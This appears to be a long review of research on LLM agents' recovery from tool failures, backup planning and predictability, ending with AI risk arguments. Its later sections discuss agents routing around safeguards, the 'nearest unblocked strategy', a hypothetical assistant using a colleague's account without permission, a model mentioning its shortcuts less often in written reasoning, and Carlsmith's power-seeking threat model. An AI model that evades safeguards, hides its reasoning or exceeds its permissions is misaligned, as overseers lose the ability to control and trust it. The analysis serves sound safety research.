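Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, introduced ToolMaze, a benchmark that varies both the available alternatives and the type of failure. Its tasks link simulated tools together. For example, an agent might look up a share price, convert it to euros and email the result. There are 100 tasks of each of these types:

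- a single chain of tools with no substitutes
- a chain in which one tool has direct substitutes
- a network in which groups of tools can replace one another
- a longer task that combines several of these choices

The researchers tested every task under five conditions, one with no failure and four with different kinds of failure, for a total of 2,000 test cases. Some failures produce an error message, while others produce a normal-looking result that is wrong, such as a negative number of items in stock. Some affect only the first call, so the agent can try again. If a failure persists, the agent has to find another route or, if there isn't one, stop and report the problem.

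When several tools could do the job, the software breaks whichever one the agent calls first and leaves the others working, so the agent can't avoid the failure by starting with a different tool.

To calculate the recovery rate, let eᵢ be 1 if run i meets the failure and 0 if it doesn't, and let rᵢ be 1 if the agent responds correctly. Then

recovery rate = Σ rᵢeᵢ / Σ eᵢ.

If the failure occurs in 80 out of 100 runs and the agent responds correctly in 20 of those 80, the recovery rate is 25%. A correct response counts even if the agent later fails the task for another reason.

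The average recovery rates for nine models, using a prompt that warned them about failures, were roughly:

| Type of failure | First call only | Lasting |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 81% | 38% |
| Wrong result without an error message | 28% | 18% |

The models were good at trying again after an error message, but they did much worse when the tool stayed broken, even though the message made the problem obvious. Without a message, recovery rates fell by another 37 percentage points on average. The fall was smaller for lasting failures, but only because the models already handled them badly.

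A backup plan doesn't help an agent that fails to notice it needs one. Suppose the courier firm's website wrongly lists the contract as delivered while the envelope is still at the front desk. The client may have agreed to accept a scan instead, but the assistant won't send one if it trusts the website.

Zhu and colleagues also measured wasted effort. A run scores 0 if the agent recovers in the fewest possible tool calls, 0.5 if it takes twice as many, and 1 if it fails the task. For lasting failures without an error message, runs averaged above 0.7. The agents kept making calls, but most of those calls didn't help.

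### Whether larger models recover better

Among the six ToolMaze models whose weights are public, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 percentage points in ordinary task success but 4.9 points in the recovery rate. These estimates are rough because the models come from several developers and differ in more than size.

Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, made a cleaner comparison between two models from the same family, with 20 billion and 120 billion weights. They tested the models with a mix of tool failures based on problems people reported in 1,774 public collections of tools. Under these failures, the average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the larger model kept no greater share of its normal score than the smaller one.

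The agents still finished more than 90% of their runs, so they usually gave a poor answer instead of stopping. Some tasks may have become impossible to answer well, because about 91% of the failures in the mix were permanent and each task relied on tools from a single server, which may have left the agent with no other source for the information.

Larger models can still recover better overall, but in both studies, extra size helped with recovery less than one might expect from how well the models performed when nothing failed.

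### What a warning in the prompt changes

Zhu and colleagues gave the models either a standard prompt or one that warned them that tools might fail and outlined how to recover. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the warning nearly doubled the success rate in runs with failures:

| Type of failure | Standard prompt | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Error message, first call only | 49.0% | 75.5% |
| Error message, lasting | 27.0% | 39.5% |
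| Wrong result, first call only | 5.8% | 27.8% |
| Wrong result, lasting | 6.0% | 25.3% |
| Average | 21.9% | 42.0% |

When no tool failed, Sonnet completed 77% of the tasks. With the warning, it did almost as well when a tool failed with an error message and trying again would work.

The warning didn't change the model's weights or give it better tools, so Sonnet must have been able to recover in many cases where it would not have done so with the standard prompt. This is some evidence of a gap between what the model can do and what it tends to do.

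But the prompt included recovery strategies as well as a warning, so both may have helped the model. Researchers could separate these effects by giving some agents only the warning and others only the strategies.

The improvement on wrong results is the most relevant to foresight. An agent is more likely to catch an impossible stock count if it considers that a tool might be wrong before it sees any error message. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on first-call failures of this kind rose from 6.8% to 43.3% with the warning. But an agent can become more suspicious of its tools without preparing a backup for any of them.

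The researchers used the warning only in runs with failures, so we don't know whether it would hurt performance when everything works. It might lead an agent to repeat calls that had succeeded or reject correct results.

### Newer models and simpler failures

Newer models did much better in *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026). This benchmark runs agents in an isolated copy of GitLab, a program that software teams use to store files and track problems, which it calls issues. In a typical task, the agent reads some files, looks through the existing issues, creates a new one, writes a separate report and checks the result. The prompt supplies the exact wording of the new issue and the report.

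The benchmark then introduces failures. For example, GitLab may refuse requests for five seconds, or carry out a request without the agent receiving the reply. In Gupta's later experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 reached the correct final state in all 84 runs where that was possible. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in all 83 of those runs that had a known result, and the much older GPT-4o mini did so in 67.

These results probably differ so much from ToolMaze's partly because the models are better, but the tasks also require less. An agent could usually get past a GitLab failure by waiting, trying again or checking whether its request had gone through. It didn't have to find a different set of tools that would produce the same result. The closest match in ToolMaze is an error message that appears only on the first call, and even older models did well on that.

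The software around the models also handled some of the recovery. In one of Gupta's earlier experiments, GPT-4o mini often ran into a rate limit, a temporary refusal to accept more requests. Adding one automatic retry raised its full successes in these cases from 21 to 46 out of 48. The later experiments always used automatic recovery, so we can't tell how well Opus 5.5 or Sol would have done without it.

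So recent agents can reliably get past simple, temporary failures, at least on a few short tasks and with helpful software around them. This fits their long time horizons, since an agent that stopped at every brief error would rarely finish a long task. We can't tell from this how they would handle ToolMaze's lasting or hidden failures.

Gupta also found that advice can make recovery worse. When an agent tried to finish too early, the software sent either detailed guidance or a neutral message offering one more turn. GPT-4o mini completed 57.4% of its runs with the guidance and 65.7% with the neutral message. In 20 matched pairs of runs, only the guided agent failed. All 20 involved rate limits of one or five seconds, and the guided agent reported that it couldn't finish instead of calling any of the six tools it still had available.

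The guidance ended with an instruction to report the task as incomplete if any required step remained blocked. That instruction may have led the model to give up, though another part of the message could have been responsible. GPT-6.1 Sol had a similar problem in an earlier experiment, where the guided agent lost 17 of 215 matched comparisons and won none. The wording of an agent's instructions can therefore affect whether it looks for an alternative.

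### Runs that go wrong gradually

All of these tests break something at a definite moment, but many real failures have no such moment. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) analysed about 7,000 runs in which 22 models attempted 108 tasks, usually three times each. In 515 combinations of model and task, the model succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

For each task, Lee listed the tools that more than half of the successful runs used. He then measured each run's overlap with a list by dividing the number of tools in both by the number in either. For example, if the list is A, B and C, and a run uses A, B and D, the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5.

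On average, overlap was 0.06 higher in successful runs than in failed runs by the same model on the same task. There was no clear difference until the second half of a run. Each call to a tool outside the list made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too.

Suppose the office assistant looks up the client's address and notices it is out of date. It corrects the contact list, finds more old addresses, and is still correcting them at four o'clock. A plan to send a scan if the courier doesn't come won't help, because the assistant never booked a courier. The plan would need a different trigger, such as a check at two o'clock on whether the contract is on its way.

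Lee argues that this kind of drift causes failure. Obstacles could also cause some of the drift, because an agent may need unusual tools to get round them. Lee acknowledges that something else about a run could affect both its choice of tools and its success. He estimates that if the third of runs with the lowest overlap were restarted three-quarters of the way through, their success rate would rise from 44.9% to 53.7%, but he didn't test this.

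After about 47% of errors, agents called the same tool again, and they did so about as often in successful runs as in failed ones. Retrying is sensible if the problem may be temporary, but a simple contingency plan could limit retries, for instance by having the agent switch to another tool after two failed attempts.

Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, found a similar problem in agents that used live websites, where about 10% of failures involved repeating the same action more than three times. But when they gave the agents one chance to revise their plans, success rates improved substantially. An agent that seems stuck may therefore have a usable alternative but consider it only when something makes it replan.

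### Whether models allow for being wrong

Huang and colleagues' study of planning commitment gives some evidence about whether models recognize that a plan may fail. Agents in the study searched for a coin in unfamiliar rooms. In one version, they received statistics about the floor plans, such as that room 3 is west of room 8 in 83% of them.

Some agents had to write a formal description of the rooms, which a separate planning program used to find a route. The researchers told these agents to fill in any missing connections. The agents often wrote probable connections into the description as facts, especially those with higher probabilities. The probabilities therefore affected which connections they included, but the finished plan made no allowance for the chance that a connection did not exist.

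The longer the route, the more likely it is to fail. If a route needs four connections and each independently has an 83% chance of existing, the chance that all four exist is 0.83⁴, or about 47%, so the route will probably fail even though each step looks safe.

This is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it may seem, because the agents had instructions to assume what they didn't know and the formal language had no convenient way to express "probably". A person given the same task might also have written down the most likely connection. When the researchers told other agents to rely only on what they had observed, those agents assumed almost nothing.

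A third version let the models choose how much to assume. When writing formal descriptions, Gemini 3 Flash made much the same mistakes as when it was told to fill in the gaps. This result comes closer to showing what the model does by default, but it covers only one model and one kind of planning.

Assuming the likely connections was also a reasonable strategy in this environment, because the statistics were accurate and an agent could plan again from where it was after a wrong guess. Agents that used the statistics needed about 40% fewer calls to the model than the cautious agents and had similar success rates. The same strategy would be more dangerous if there were only one signed original and nobody could call the courier back.

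### Preparation by models and by their designers

Aghzal and colleagues happened to record a model including a backup in a plan. The task was to open a video game walkthrough on a website. Before anything had gone wrong, the model wrote a plan that included searching elsewhere on the site if it didn't find a suitable walkthrough.

The researchers compared models' plans with plans based on human annotations. The human plan for this task had no such step, so they classified the model's fallback as unmatched. A scoring method like this counts a sensible backup as an extra step. One example can't show how often models write backups, and we don't know whether this one would have affected what the agent did.

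In other cases, designers add the preparation themselves. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied failures in which a request succeeds but the confirmation gets lost. If an agent charges a customer for a subscription and sees only a timeout, trying again may charge the customer twice. When there was no failure, two small language models completed 83.5% of runs. In the cases they could complete under those conditions, they recovered correctly from a lost confirmation only 46.7% of the time.

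One precaution is to attach a unique key to a request before sending it, so that the server can recognize a repeat. When the software attached keys, the models recovered every time on the three tasks whose servers kept track of them. Without keys, they had recovered 40% of the time on one of those tasks, renewing a subscription. The average gain across all the tasks was 10.7 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant, partly because many of the servers ignored the keys.

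The key is only useful if it is on the first request, so an agent has to prepare for a timeout before it happens. But the models didn't decide to add the keys, so their success is evidence of how the software was designed, not of their inclination to prepare.

Similarly, *Agent Team Work Zone* (2026) describes software that makes coding agents save notes so they can resume work later. If an agent is about to go idle and hasn't saved for 15 minutes, the software stops it and reminds it to save. The designers didn't want saving to depend on anyone remembering to do it. Someone who saw only the notes could easily credit the agent with foresight, even if the software had prompted it to save them.

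Designers can also make a model look for problems before it acts. In *PreFlect* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the agent criticizes its plan using a list of common mistakes from past runs, such as choosing an ineffective tool, and then revises it. *PreFlect* did better than methods that reflect only after a failure, probably in part because it also lets the agent replan during the task. In the formula for what a backup is worth, criticism like this mainly reduces p, the chance that the first plan fails. It doesn't necessarily produce a second plan.

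*Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) studied systems in which a second model monitors an agent and intervenes when it predicts a failure. Intervening may rescue a run that would have failed, but it may also disrupt one that would have succeeded. If an agent would succeed in 80 out of 100 runs, and interruptions rescue 30% of the failures but spoil 10% of the successes, interrupting every run would rescue six runs and spoil eight.

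### How to test unprompted preparation

It is hard to find published experiments that directly measure whether language models prepare backups unprompted. The office example could be adapted into one. An agent has to deliver a contract, and the courier firm's records show it misses 20% of collections. Before three o'clock, the agent can ask the client to accept a scan if the courier doesn't come. The instructions don't mention failure or backups.

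Preparing must have a cost, or an agent could do well by preparing for everything. With the same values as in the earlier calculation of what a backup is worth, the agent would get 100 points for a delivery and lose 2 for each message to the client. The researchers could then compare four versions:

| Version | Average gain from asking early | Cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client boards a plane at three and can't reply | 18 | 2 | Ask |
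| Courier never misses a collection | 0 | 2 | Don't ask |
| Client replies quickly all afternoon | 1 | 2 | Don't ask |
| Client boards a plane, but messages are expensive | 18 | 30 | Don't ask |

The version with the reliable courier is a control, like the straight pipes in the experiments with children. It shows whether the agent still prepares when there is nothing to prepare for.

The main measurement should be whether the agent asks about a scan before three. Whether it delivers the contract depends partly on luck, since an unprepared agent will succeed whenever the courier comes and a prepared one can still fail. The researchers should also record whether the agent checked the courier's records and the client's calendar, because it can't respond to a risk it hasn't seen.

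If the agent usually asks when the client is about to board a plane and rarely asks in the other versions, it is weighing the value of a backup against its cost, which would be good evidence for the inclination claim. If it asks equally often in all four versions, it probably has a habit of sending such messages. If it asks before the flight even when messages are expensive, it recognizes the danger but gives too little weight to the cost.

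If the agent rarely asks in any version, the researchers could repeat the version with the flight and cheap messages, adding an instruction to prepare for the courier not coming. If the agent then contacts the client, it was able to prepare but not inclined to. If it still doesn't, they could ask it how likely the courier is to fail and what it could do about that. A wrong answer to the first question would suggest that the agent misjudged the risk, and a poor answer to the second would suggest that it couldn't find an alternative.

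The agent might also write that it will send a scan if necessary, but never ask the client, which was the one thing it had to do before three. Its stated intention would sound like a contingency plan, but the agent would not have prepared for it. To test whether an agent that did ask also follows through, the researchers could make the courier fail in some runs and see whether the agent sends the scan.

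With 100 runs of each version, a difference between asking 50% of the time and 30% would be about three standard errors, so it would be unlikely to arise by chance. But 100 runs of one story could still mislead, because a model might treat an unusual detail like the flight as a hint. The researchers should therefore use many different tasks and include irrelevant details. They should also run the same model with different software around it, and check that the software doesn't prepare the backup itself.

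Researchers could run a simpler test with the two doors from Chowdhury and colleagues. Guessing wastes four steps on average, so an agent that compares the extra steps should visit the switch when the detour is two steps and skip it when the detour is six. This would test whether the agent takes extra steps to get information it can use to choose a branch, but not whether it arranges an alternative that would otherwise disappear.

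## Predicting an agent that has more than one way to its goal

An observer can try to predict whether an agent will reach its goal or which route it will take. Extra routes usually make success more likely but the route harder to guess. An observer who knows about only one route can be wrong about both the outcome and the route.

### Three ways to deliver a contract

Suppose the assistant can send the contract by courier, email a scan, or ask a colleague to drive it over. The courier has a 0.6 chance of success, the scan 0.5 and the colleague 0.4. The assistant tries them in that order, has time for all three, and stops as soon as one works. Assume for now that the failures are independent, so one failure doesn't change the chance of another.

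The client doesn't get the contract only if all three routes fail, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.12. So she gets it with a probability of 0.88. The probability that it reaches her by courier is 0.6, by scan 0.2 and through the colleague 0.08.

An observer who predicts that the client will have the contract by five will be right 88% of the time, while one who predicts that the courier will deliver it will be right 60% of the time. If the assistant tried the routes in the opposite order, the client would be just as likely to get the contract, but the courier would deliver it only 18% of the time. We therefore need to know which route the assistant prefers to forecast the route, but not to forecast the outcome.

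If the courier firm closes for the day, the assistant still succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70. The probability for an assistant that knew only about the courier would drop from 0.6 to 0. On any afternoon when the courier comes, nobody could tell the two assistants apart by their behavior.

The forecast is the same whether the assistant thought of the scan at one o'clock or at 3:15, as long as the scan is equally likely to work. To forecast the outcome, an observer needs to know which alternatives will be available after a failure and whether the agent will find them. A contingency plan in the strict sense matters only if it changes the chance that an alternative will be available or that the agent will find it.

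### Routes that fail together

The figure of 0.88 is too high if the routes share a weak point. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a signature is missing, in which case the client will reject the contract however it arrives. Each route has the same overall chance of success as before, so the courier must succeed 75% of the time when the signatures are complete, because 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The equivalent figures are 62.5% for the scan and 50% for the colleague. The chance that at least one route works is now

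0.8 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.375 × 0.5) ≈ 0.76.

The same method gives the other figures in this table:

| Assistant's routes | Courier firm open | Courier firm closed |
|---|---|---|
| Courier only | 0.60 | 0 |
| Three routes, independent failures | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Three routes, 20% chance of a missing signature | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Three routes, 40% chance of a missing signature | 0.60 | 0.57 |

In the last row, the courier fails only when a signature is missing, so the scan and the colleague never rescue a delivery while the firm is open. Closing the firm would still barely make a difference, because the assistant could use those backups instead. Backups can therefore help against someone who blocks the first route even if they don't help against bad luck. An observer who noticed only that they never rescue a delivery might wrongly conclude that they are worthless and that closing the firm would stop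 the assistant.

In practice, an agent's different approaches can fail on many of the same tasks. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare*, had language models attempt 500 real software repairs using four ways of organizing the work, such as following a fixed plan or dividing the job into subtasks. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, each approach solved between 37% and 44% of the tasks. If their failures had been independent, at least one approach would have solved about 87% of the tasks, but the actual figure was 55%. Some tasks are probably hard for this model however it organizes the work.

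### What an opponent can predict about a chess program

In 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an online article on AI alignment, points out that anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. A weaker player therefore can't predict all its moves, but the more confident she is that the program is strong, the more confident she can be that it will win. This combination of uncertainty about the moves and confidence about the result is called Vingean uncertainty, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

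Suppose the weaker player writes down a probability for each move Deep Blue might make next, and a second program picks its moves at random using exactly those probabilities. Her forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but she should expect to lose to Deep Blue and may well beat the random one. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, the move is probably better than she realized, whereas the same move from the random program is probably a blunder.

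In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) offers a proof that people cannot precisely and consistently predict the actions of a system smarter than any person. He argues that anyone who could do so could make the same decisions and would therefore be just as smart, which is a contradiction. At most, this rules out predicting every decision. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical forecasts can still do better than chance. Many decisions are also easy to predict because one option is obviously best. For example, a brilliant assistant will probably use the office's usual courier if that courier has always been reliable.

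Arbital also limits the principle to areas too complicated for perfect play. In noughts and crosses, a person can learn a best move for every position, so greater intelligence gives an opponent no advantage. The principle also applies only to prediction without a machine's help. One reader objected that someone could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper, though it would take impossibly long. More practically, a developer with a copy of an AI system can run it in a sufficiently realistic simulation of the situation.

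Confidence in the result depends on knowing the goal. If Deep Blue's programmers had set it to lose to a child without making it obvious that the loss was deliberate, a stronger program would have been less likely to win. Likewise, if the assistant's real goal is a task list with every item ticked, a more capable assistant is more likely to get every item ticked, but not necessarily more likely to get the delivery made.

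It also depends on knowing how capable the agent is. Suppose the manager is 90% sure that her new assistant is competent, and at two o'clock it cancels the courier without explanation. She thinks a competent assistant would do something this strange on one afternoon in 100, and an incompetent one on ten in 100. The probability that the assistant is competent is now

(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 0.47.

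So she should be less confident that the client will get the contract. A strange move by Deep Blue was more likely to be good because there was already strong evidence of its ability. There may be no such evidence for an assistant doing an unfamiliar task.

### Which alternative comes next

Alignment researchers predict, more specifically, that when someone rules out an agent's preferred action, the agent will turn to the most similar action that the rule doesn't cover. They call this the "nearest unblocked strategy." Similar actions tend to have similar results, so a close variant of the best action will often be nearly as good. Companies sometimes do this when a new law bans a profitable practice, switching to something almost identical that is still legal. If the manager tells the assistant to stop using couriers because they cost too much, it might send the envelope by taxi.

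This is most likely when the agent chooses actions by their results, there are too many similar actions to list, and the rule doesn't fully cover what its author wants to prevent. An assistant that understood the manager's concern about money wouldn't call a taxi either.

But an agent that chooses by results will take the best remaining option, which may not be the most similar one. If a flood has closed the roads, the most similar alternative to a courier is another courier, who can't get through either. It can also be unclear which option is most similar. A colleague's car is like a courier because both carry paper, while a scan is like a courier because the assistant can arrange either without bothering anyone in the office. If observers choose the measure of similarity after seeing what the agent did, almost anything it did will seem to confirm the prediction.

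A fair test would have people rank the alternatives by similarity to the original plan before the experiment. It would also ensure that the most similar option isn't the one most likely to succeed, for instance by giving a second courier firm a 0.3 chance of success and the scan 0.5. When the first firm becomes unavailable, an agent that chooses by similarity should book the second firm, and one that chooses by chance of success should send the scan. The test would make the firm unavailable by a rule in some runs and by an accident in others, because the agent can infer something about what the manager wants from a rule.

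The evidence covered so far doesn't settle the matter. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model ended its line with "habit" instead, which is close to using a backup plan. But Lee found that agents called the same tool again after about 47% of errors. An observer predicting an agent's next step after an error might therefore do better to expect a second attempt than any one alternative.

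### What successful deliveries leave unknown

In the game with the growing pile of dollars, player 1's strategy includes a choice at three dollars even if he ends the game by taking the first. That choice matters because of what player 2 expects, although player 1 doesn't need it in order to act. He takes the first dollar because he expects her to take two if he leaves it, and she would take two because she expects him to take three.

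Rubinstein argued that an equilibrium strategy describes both a player's plan and the considerations that make it optimal. On this view, the part about three dollars is better understood as player 2's belief about player 1 than as something player 1 has decided.

The manager is in a similar position if she has watched 200 deliveries and the courier has come every time. However sure she is that the assistant would send a scan if the courier didn't come, none of those deliveries has tested that belief. A colleague who believes the assistant would just wait for instructions would have predicted every delivery equally well.

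Game theorists call a stable situation of this kind a self-confirming equilibrium. *Rational play in games* (Bonanno, 2021) explains that each player responds sensibly to her beliefs, which are correct about everything that happens but may be wrong about what would happen otherwise. In one example, two players avoid giving a third player a turn. One believes the third player would go left, and the other believes he would go right. At least one of them is wrong, but neither finds out because the third player never moves.

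Bonanno questions whether a theory of rational play needs to include what the third player would have done, and proposes describing only what players actually do. Such a description would be enough to forecast deliveries on ordinary afternoons, but not to predict what happens when the courier firm closes.

Waiting for a failure can take a long time. If the courier misses 2% of collections, there is about a 13% chance that he won't miss any of the next 100. The manager could learn more by arranging for him not to come on a few test afternoons.

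### Working out the goal from the first few steps

An observer can also try to infer the agent's goal from its early actions and then work out what else would serve that goal. Gordon (2020), in *Building machines that better understand human goals*, describes an MIT program that does this. For each possible goal, the program generates the next few steps of a plan. It then discards the plans that don't match what the agent does and extends the rest. If a friend makes dough, for example, the program can rule out soup but can't yet choose between apple pie and pecan pie.

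The program doesn't assume the agent plans perfectly, so it can sometimes recognize a goal from a plan too short-sighted to succeed. It inferred the right goal 75% of the time, though only in small problems with a fixed list of goals.

A successful first plan may reveal very little about the goal. An assistant whose goal is to get a contract to the client will book a courier, but so will one whose goal is only to tick the item off its list, so the booking doesn't help an observer tell them apart. Suppose that if the courier doesn't come, the first assistant would send a scan 90% of the time and the second only 10% of the time. Seeing a scan would then favour the first goal by nine to one. The observer learns most about the goal after the first plan fails, when there may be little time left to use the information.

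Using a language model to infer the goal doesn't remove this difficulty. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were overconfident when given only a few actions. A model used to monitor the office might therefore name one goal for the assistant at five past one, when the booking could still fit several.

Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, predict behaviour without inferring a goal. Their method has a language model write many short computer programs that might have produced the actions seen so far. It then weights each program using

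p(program | actions) ∝ p(actions | program) × p(program).

One method for predicting an agent considers different programs the agent might be following and gives more weight to those that would have produced its observed actions. For example, a household robot that picks up a toy might be tidying the bedroom or moving toys to the living room chairs. If it then puts the toy on a chair, the programs for moving toys to chairs gain weight. The method outperformed competing methods by as much as 50%, and it predicted people's moves in a simple grid world about as well as other people did.

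Jha and colleagues favour short programs, which usually generalize better, but this preference can make their method miss a backup plan. "Book a courier" and "book a courier, and send a scan if he doesn't come" explain 200 successful deliveries equally well, so the method prefers the shorter program. The method also has the language model assume that the agent follows a fixed routine, even if the agent is making complex plans. This works well for routine behaviour, but the resulting program may not predict what the agent does when the routine first breaks down.

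### Whether agents follow the plans they write

One could also try to predict an agent by reading its own plan. Oota and colleagues tested whether agents follow their plans in a common setup, where a model writes a plan and then acts one step at a time with the plan available to it, but nothing forces it to follow the plan. They counted a run as keeping the plan's structure if the agent carried out every step they could check in the stated order, even if it took extra steps in between.

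The researchers report that agents kept the structure in only about 22–45% of runs on household, web and software tasks, and one model kept it in just 12% of runs on the software tasks. On a second set of web tasks, the range was 42–68%. Agents kept the structure less often when plans were longer. On the household tasks, they kept it for 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, 5–21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones.

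These figures are for three models with public weights, and the measurement is rough. The researchers' checking program agreed only weakly with human judges, but two human judges agreed with each other hardly any better. An agent may also have a good reason to depart from its plan. If it finds the mug in the sink, it doesn't need to search the cupboard. A strict check could penalize an agent for skipping a backup step it turned out not to need.

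Still, anyone predicting the agents' routes from these plans would often have been wrong. The plans didn't help much to predict outcomes either. On the household tasks, the correlation between a plan's rated quality and the agent's success was never above 0.19.

An observer can rely more on a plan if the surrounding software enforces it. Oota and colleagues also built versions in which the software dispatched the parts of the plan, so the agent couldn't quietly switch to a different structure. To predict an agent from its plan, we therefore need to know what the software does with the plan after the model writes it.

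Written reasoning can reveal alternatives that never make it into a plan. If the assistant writes at 1:05 that the client might accept a scan, the observer learns of a second route. The observer learns much less when the assistant doesn't mention a scan, since current models can do a fair amount of reasoning without writing it down. In October 2026, Google described a training run in which an accidental penalty led a model to mention its shortcuts less often, which didn't mean it took fewer.

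### Unpredictable because capable, or because inconsistent

An agent may take different routes to its goal because it adapts to circumstances or because it behaves inconsistently in the same circumstances. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents* (2026) cites an earlier study in which agents answering questions produced between 2.0 and 4.2 different sequences of actions per ten runs of the same task. Less consistent agents were more likely to fail. But *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) points out that an agent can also fail in the same way every time.

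Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied how much of models' error comes from inconsistency. They split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ between attempts. The researchers define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error.

Suppose a delivery is due at five. One assistant is always 20 minutes late, so its bias is 20, its variance is 0, and its error is 400. Its error-incoherence is 0. Another is equally likely to be 20 minutes early or late. On average it is on time, so its bias is 0, but its variance is 400 and its error-incoherence is 1. Both have the same error, but only the first assistant's next delivery is easy to predict.

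The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions, software tasks and safety tests, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This was also true between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which were similarly accurate. Larger models were more consistent in their errors on easy questions, but not on the hardest ones. The researchers concluded that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

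Critics objected to both the measure and the conclusion. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM pointed out that a model that almost never makes mistakes would still count as highly incoherent if its few small errors were mostly variance. Such a model could be very good at pursuing a goal. He also argued that larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments.

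In a reply to the critique, one of the researchers agreed that "coherence" had been a confusing word and that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for alignment. Another defended the main argument, which is that if a model's errors are mostly variance, any unwanted goal it pursues is less likely to be the same from one run to the next, so the effects of its bad behaviour are less likely to accumulate.

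*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the result on longer reasoning. For many questions, a short argument could plausibly lead to only one or two of the answers, while a long one could lead to any of them. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, regardless of the model. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues still call the link between longer tasks and inconsistent errors their most robust finding. They did the research in summer 2025, and newer models may fail differently.

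The measure can't show whether an agent has backup plans, because it compares only results. An assistant that delivers the contract by courier on Monday, by scan on Tuesday and by car on Wednesday makes no errors, although its route is hard to predict.

To find out why the route varies, an observer could rerun the same afternoon many times with the courier available. An assistant that prefers the courier and keeps the scan as a backup should book him nearly every time. If an assistant sometimes books him, sometimes sends a scan and sometimes does nothing, differences in its circumstances can't explain the variation. The observer could then repeat the runs with the courier firm closed. An assistant with a working backup should switch to the scan and usually still deliver the contract. An inconsistent assistant might also send a scan, but no more often than before.

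## What backup planning changes in judging risk

People often judge an agent's safety by whether a safeguard stops it from doing a particular harmful thing and whether it has behaved well so far. Both are weaker evidence of safety if the agent can find another way to reach its goal when its first plan fails. How much weaker depends on which alternatives it is willing to use.

### From planning ability to weak evidence of safety

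Carlsmith worries about systems with three properties. They outperform the best people at tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, business strategy or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out. They are also strategically aware, meaning the models they use in planning represent fairly accurately what would happen if they gained and kept power over people. The office assistant makes plans, but knowing, for example, that a colleague's account would let it spend more money would make it only slightly strategically aware.

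Carlsmith's argument starts from the premise that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build these systems, and people will have strong incentives to do so. The next premise is that systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use. The remaining premises are that some systems will then seek power and cause enormous damage, that this will grow until humanity has permanently lost control, and that this loss would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the probability of all this at about 5% in 2021 and at more than 10% a year later.

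Backup plans matter most when people try to stop the damage. Carlsmith compares a power-seeking agent with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. If a wall holds contamination back, engineers only have to maintain it, whereas an agent might look for a way around the wall.

A more modest argument concerns what an assessor can conclude from the evidence, and it doesn't require a catastrophe:

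1. The agent makes plans to reach some result and carries them out.
2. It has several routes to that result, or could find them.
3. At least one of the routes is harmful.
4. If its preferred route fails, it may take a harmful one.
5. A safeguard that closes one harmful route leaves any others open.
6. As long as the preferred route works, nobody sees what the agent would do if it failed.

If an agent makes backup plans, closing one harmful route or watching the agent behave well while its first plan works gives only weak evidence that it is safe.

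None of these steps requires a harmful goal. Suppose the courier doesn't come and the assistant could pay for an expensive taxi by signing in to a colleague's account without asking. The manager's goal of getting a contract delivered is harmless, but this way of achieving it is not. A harmful goal would make steps 3 and 4 much easier to establish, because any route that reached the goal would do harm.

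An agent with a harmful goal can behave well for months only if it lacks an opportunity to do harm or is hiding what it wants, whereas an agent with a harmless goal can do so simply because its couriers turn up. If couriers miss 2% of collections, a record of 1,000 deliveries without misconduct includes only about 20 occasions when the assistant had to find another way. With no misconduct on those 20, we still couldn't rule out at the 95% confidence level that it would misbehave on 13% of such occasions.

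The fifth step is weaker than it looks, because one safeguard can sometimes close many routes. In the earlier example with three independent routes, closing the courier firm reduced the chance of delivery only from 88% to 70%. But if the assistant can spend money only through a system that requires the manager's approval for each purchase, that requirement covers every firm and taxi. An assessor should give more weight to a safeguard at a point that all the harmful routes share.

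### Why the ability to plan is not a motive

Critics mostly dispute the fourth step. An assistant that can think of using a colleague's account may have no inclination to do it, just as most people who know where a neighbour keeps a spare key never use it.

Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed the debate over whether advanced systems would seek power. In one objection they discuss, which resembles Thorstad's, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel argues that human intentions, training methods and technical limits will constrain the goals that AI systems develop, so what is useful for most conceivable goals may not be useful for theirs. They also discuss Eric Drexler's objection that developers can and should build advanced AI without goals in the relevant sense. For example, a program that wrote delivery plans and left every action to the staff wouldn't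 satisfy the first step of the argument.

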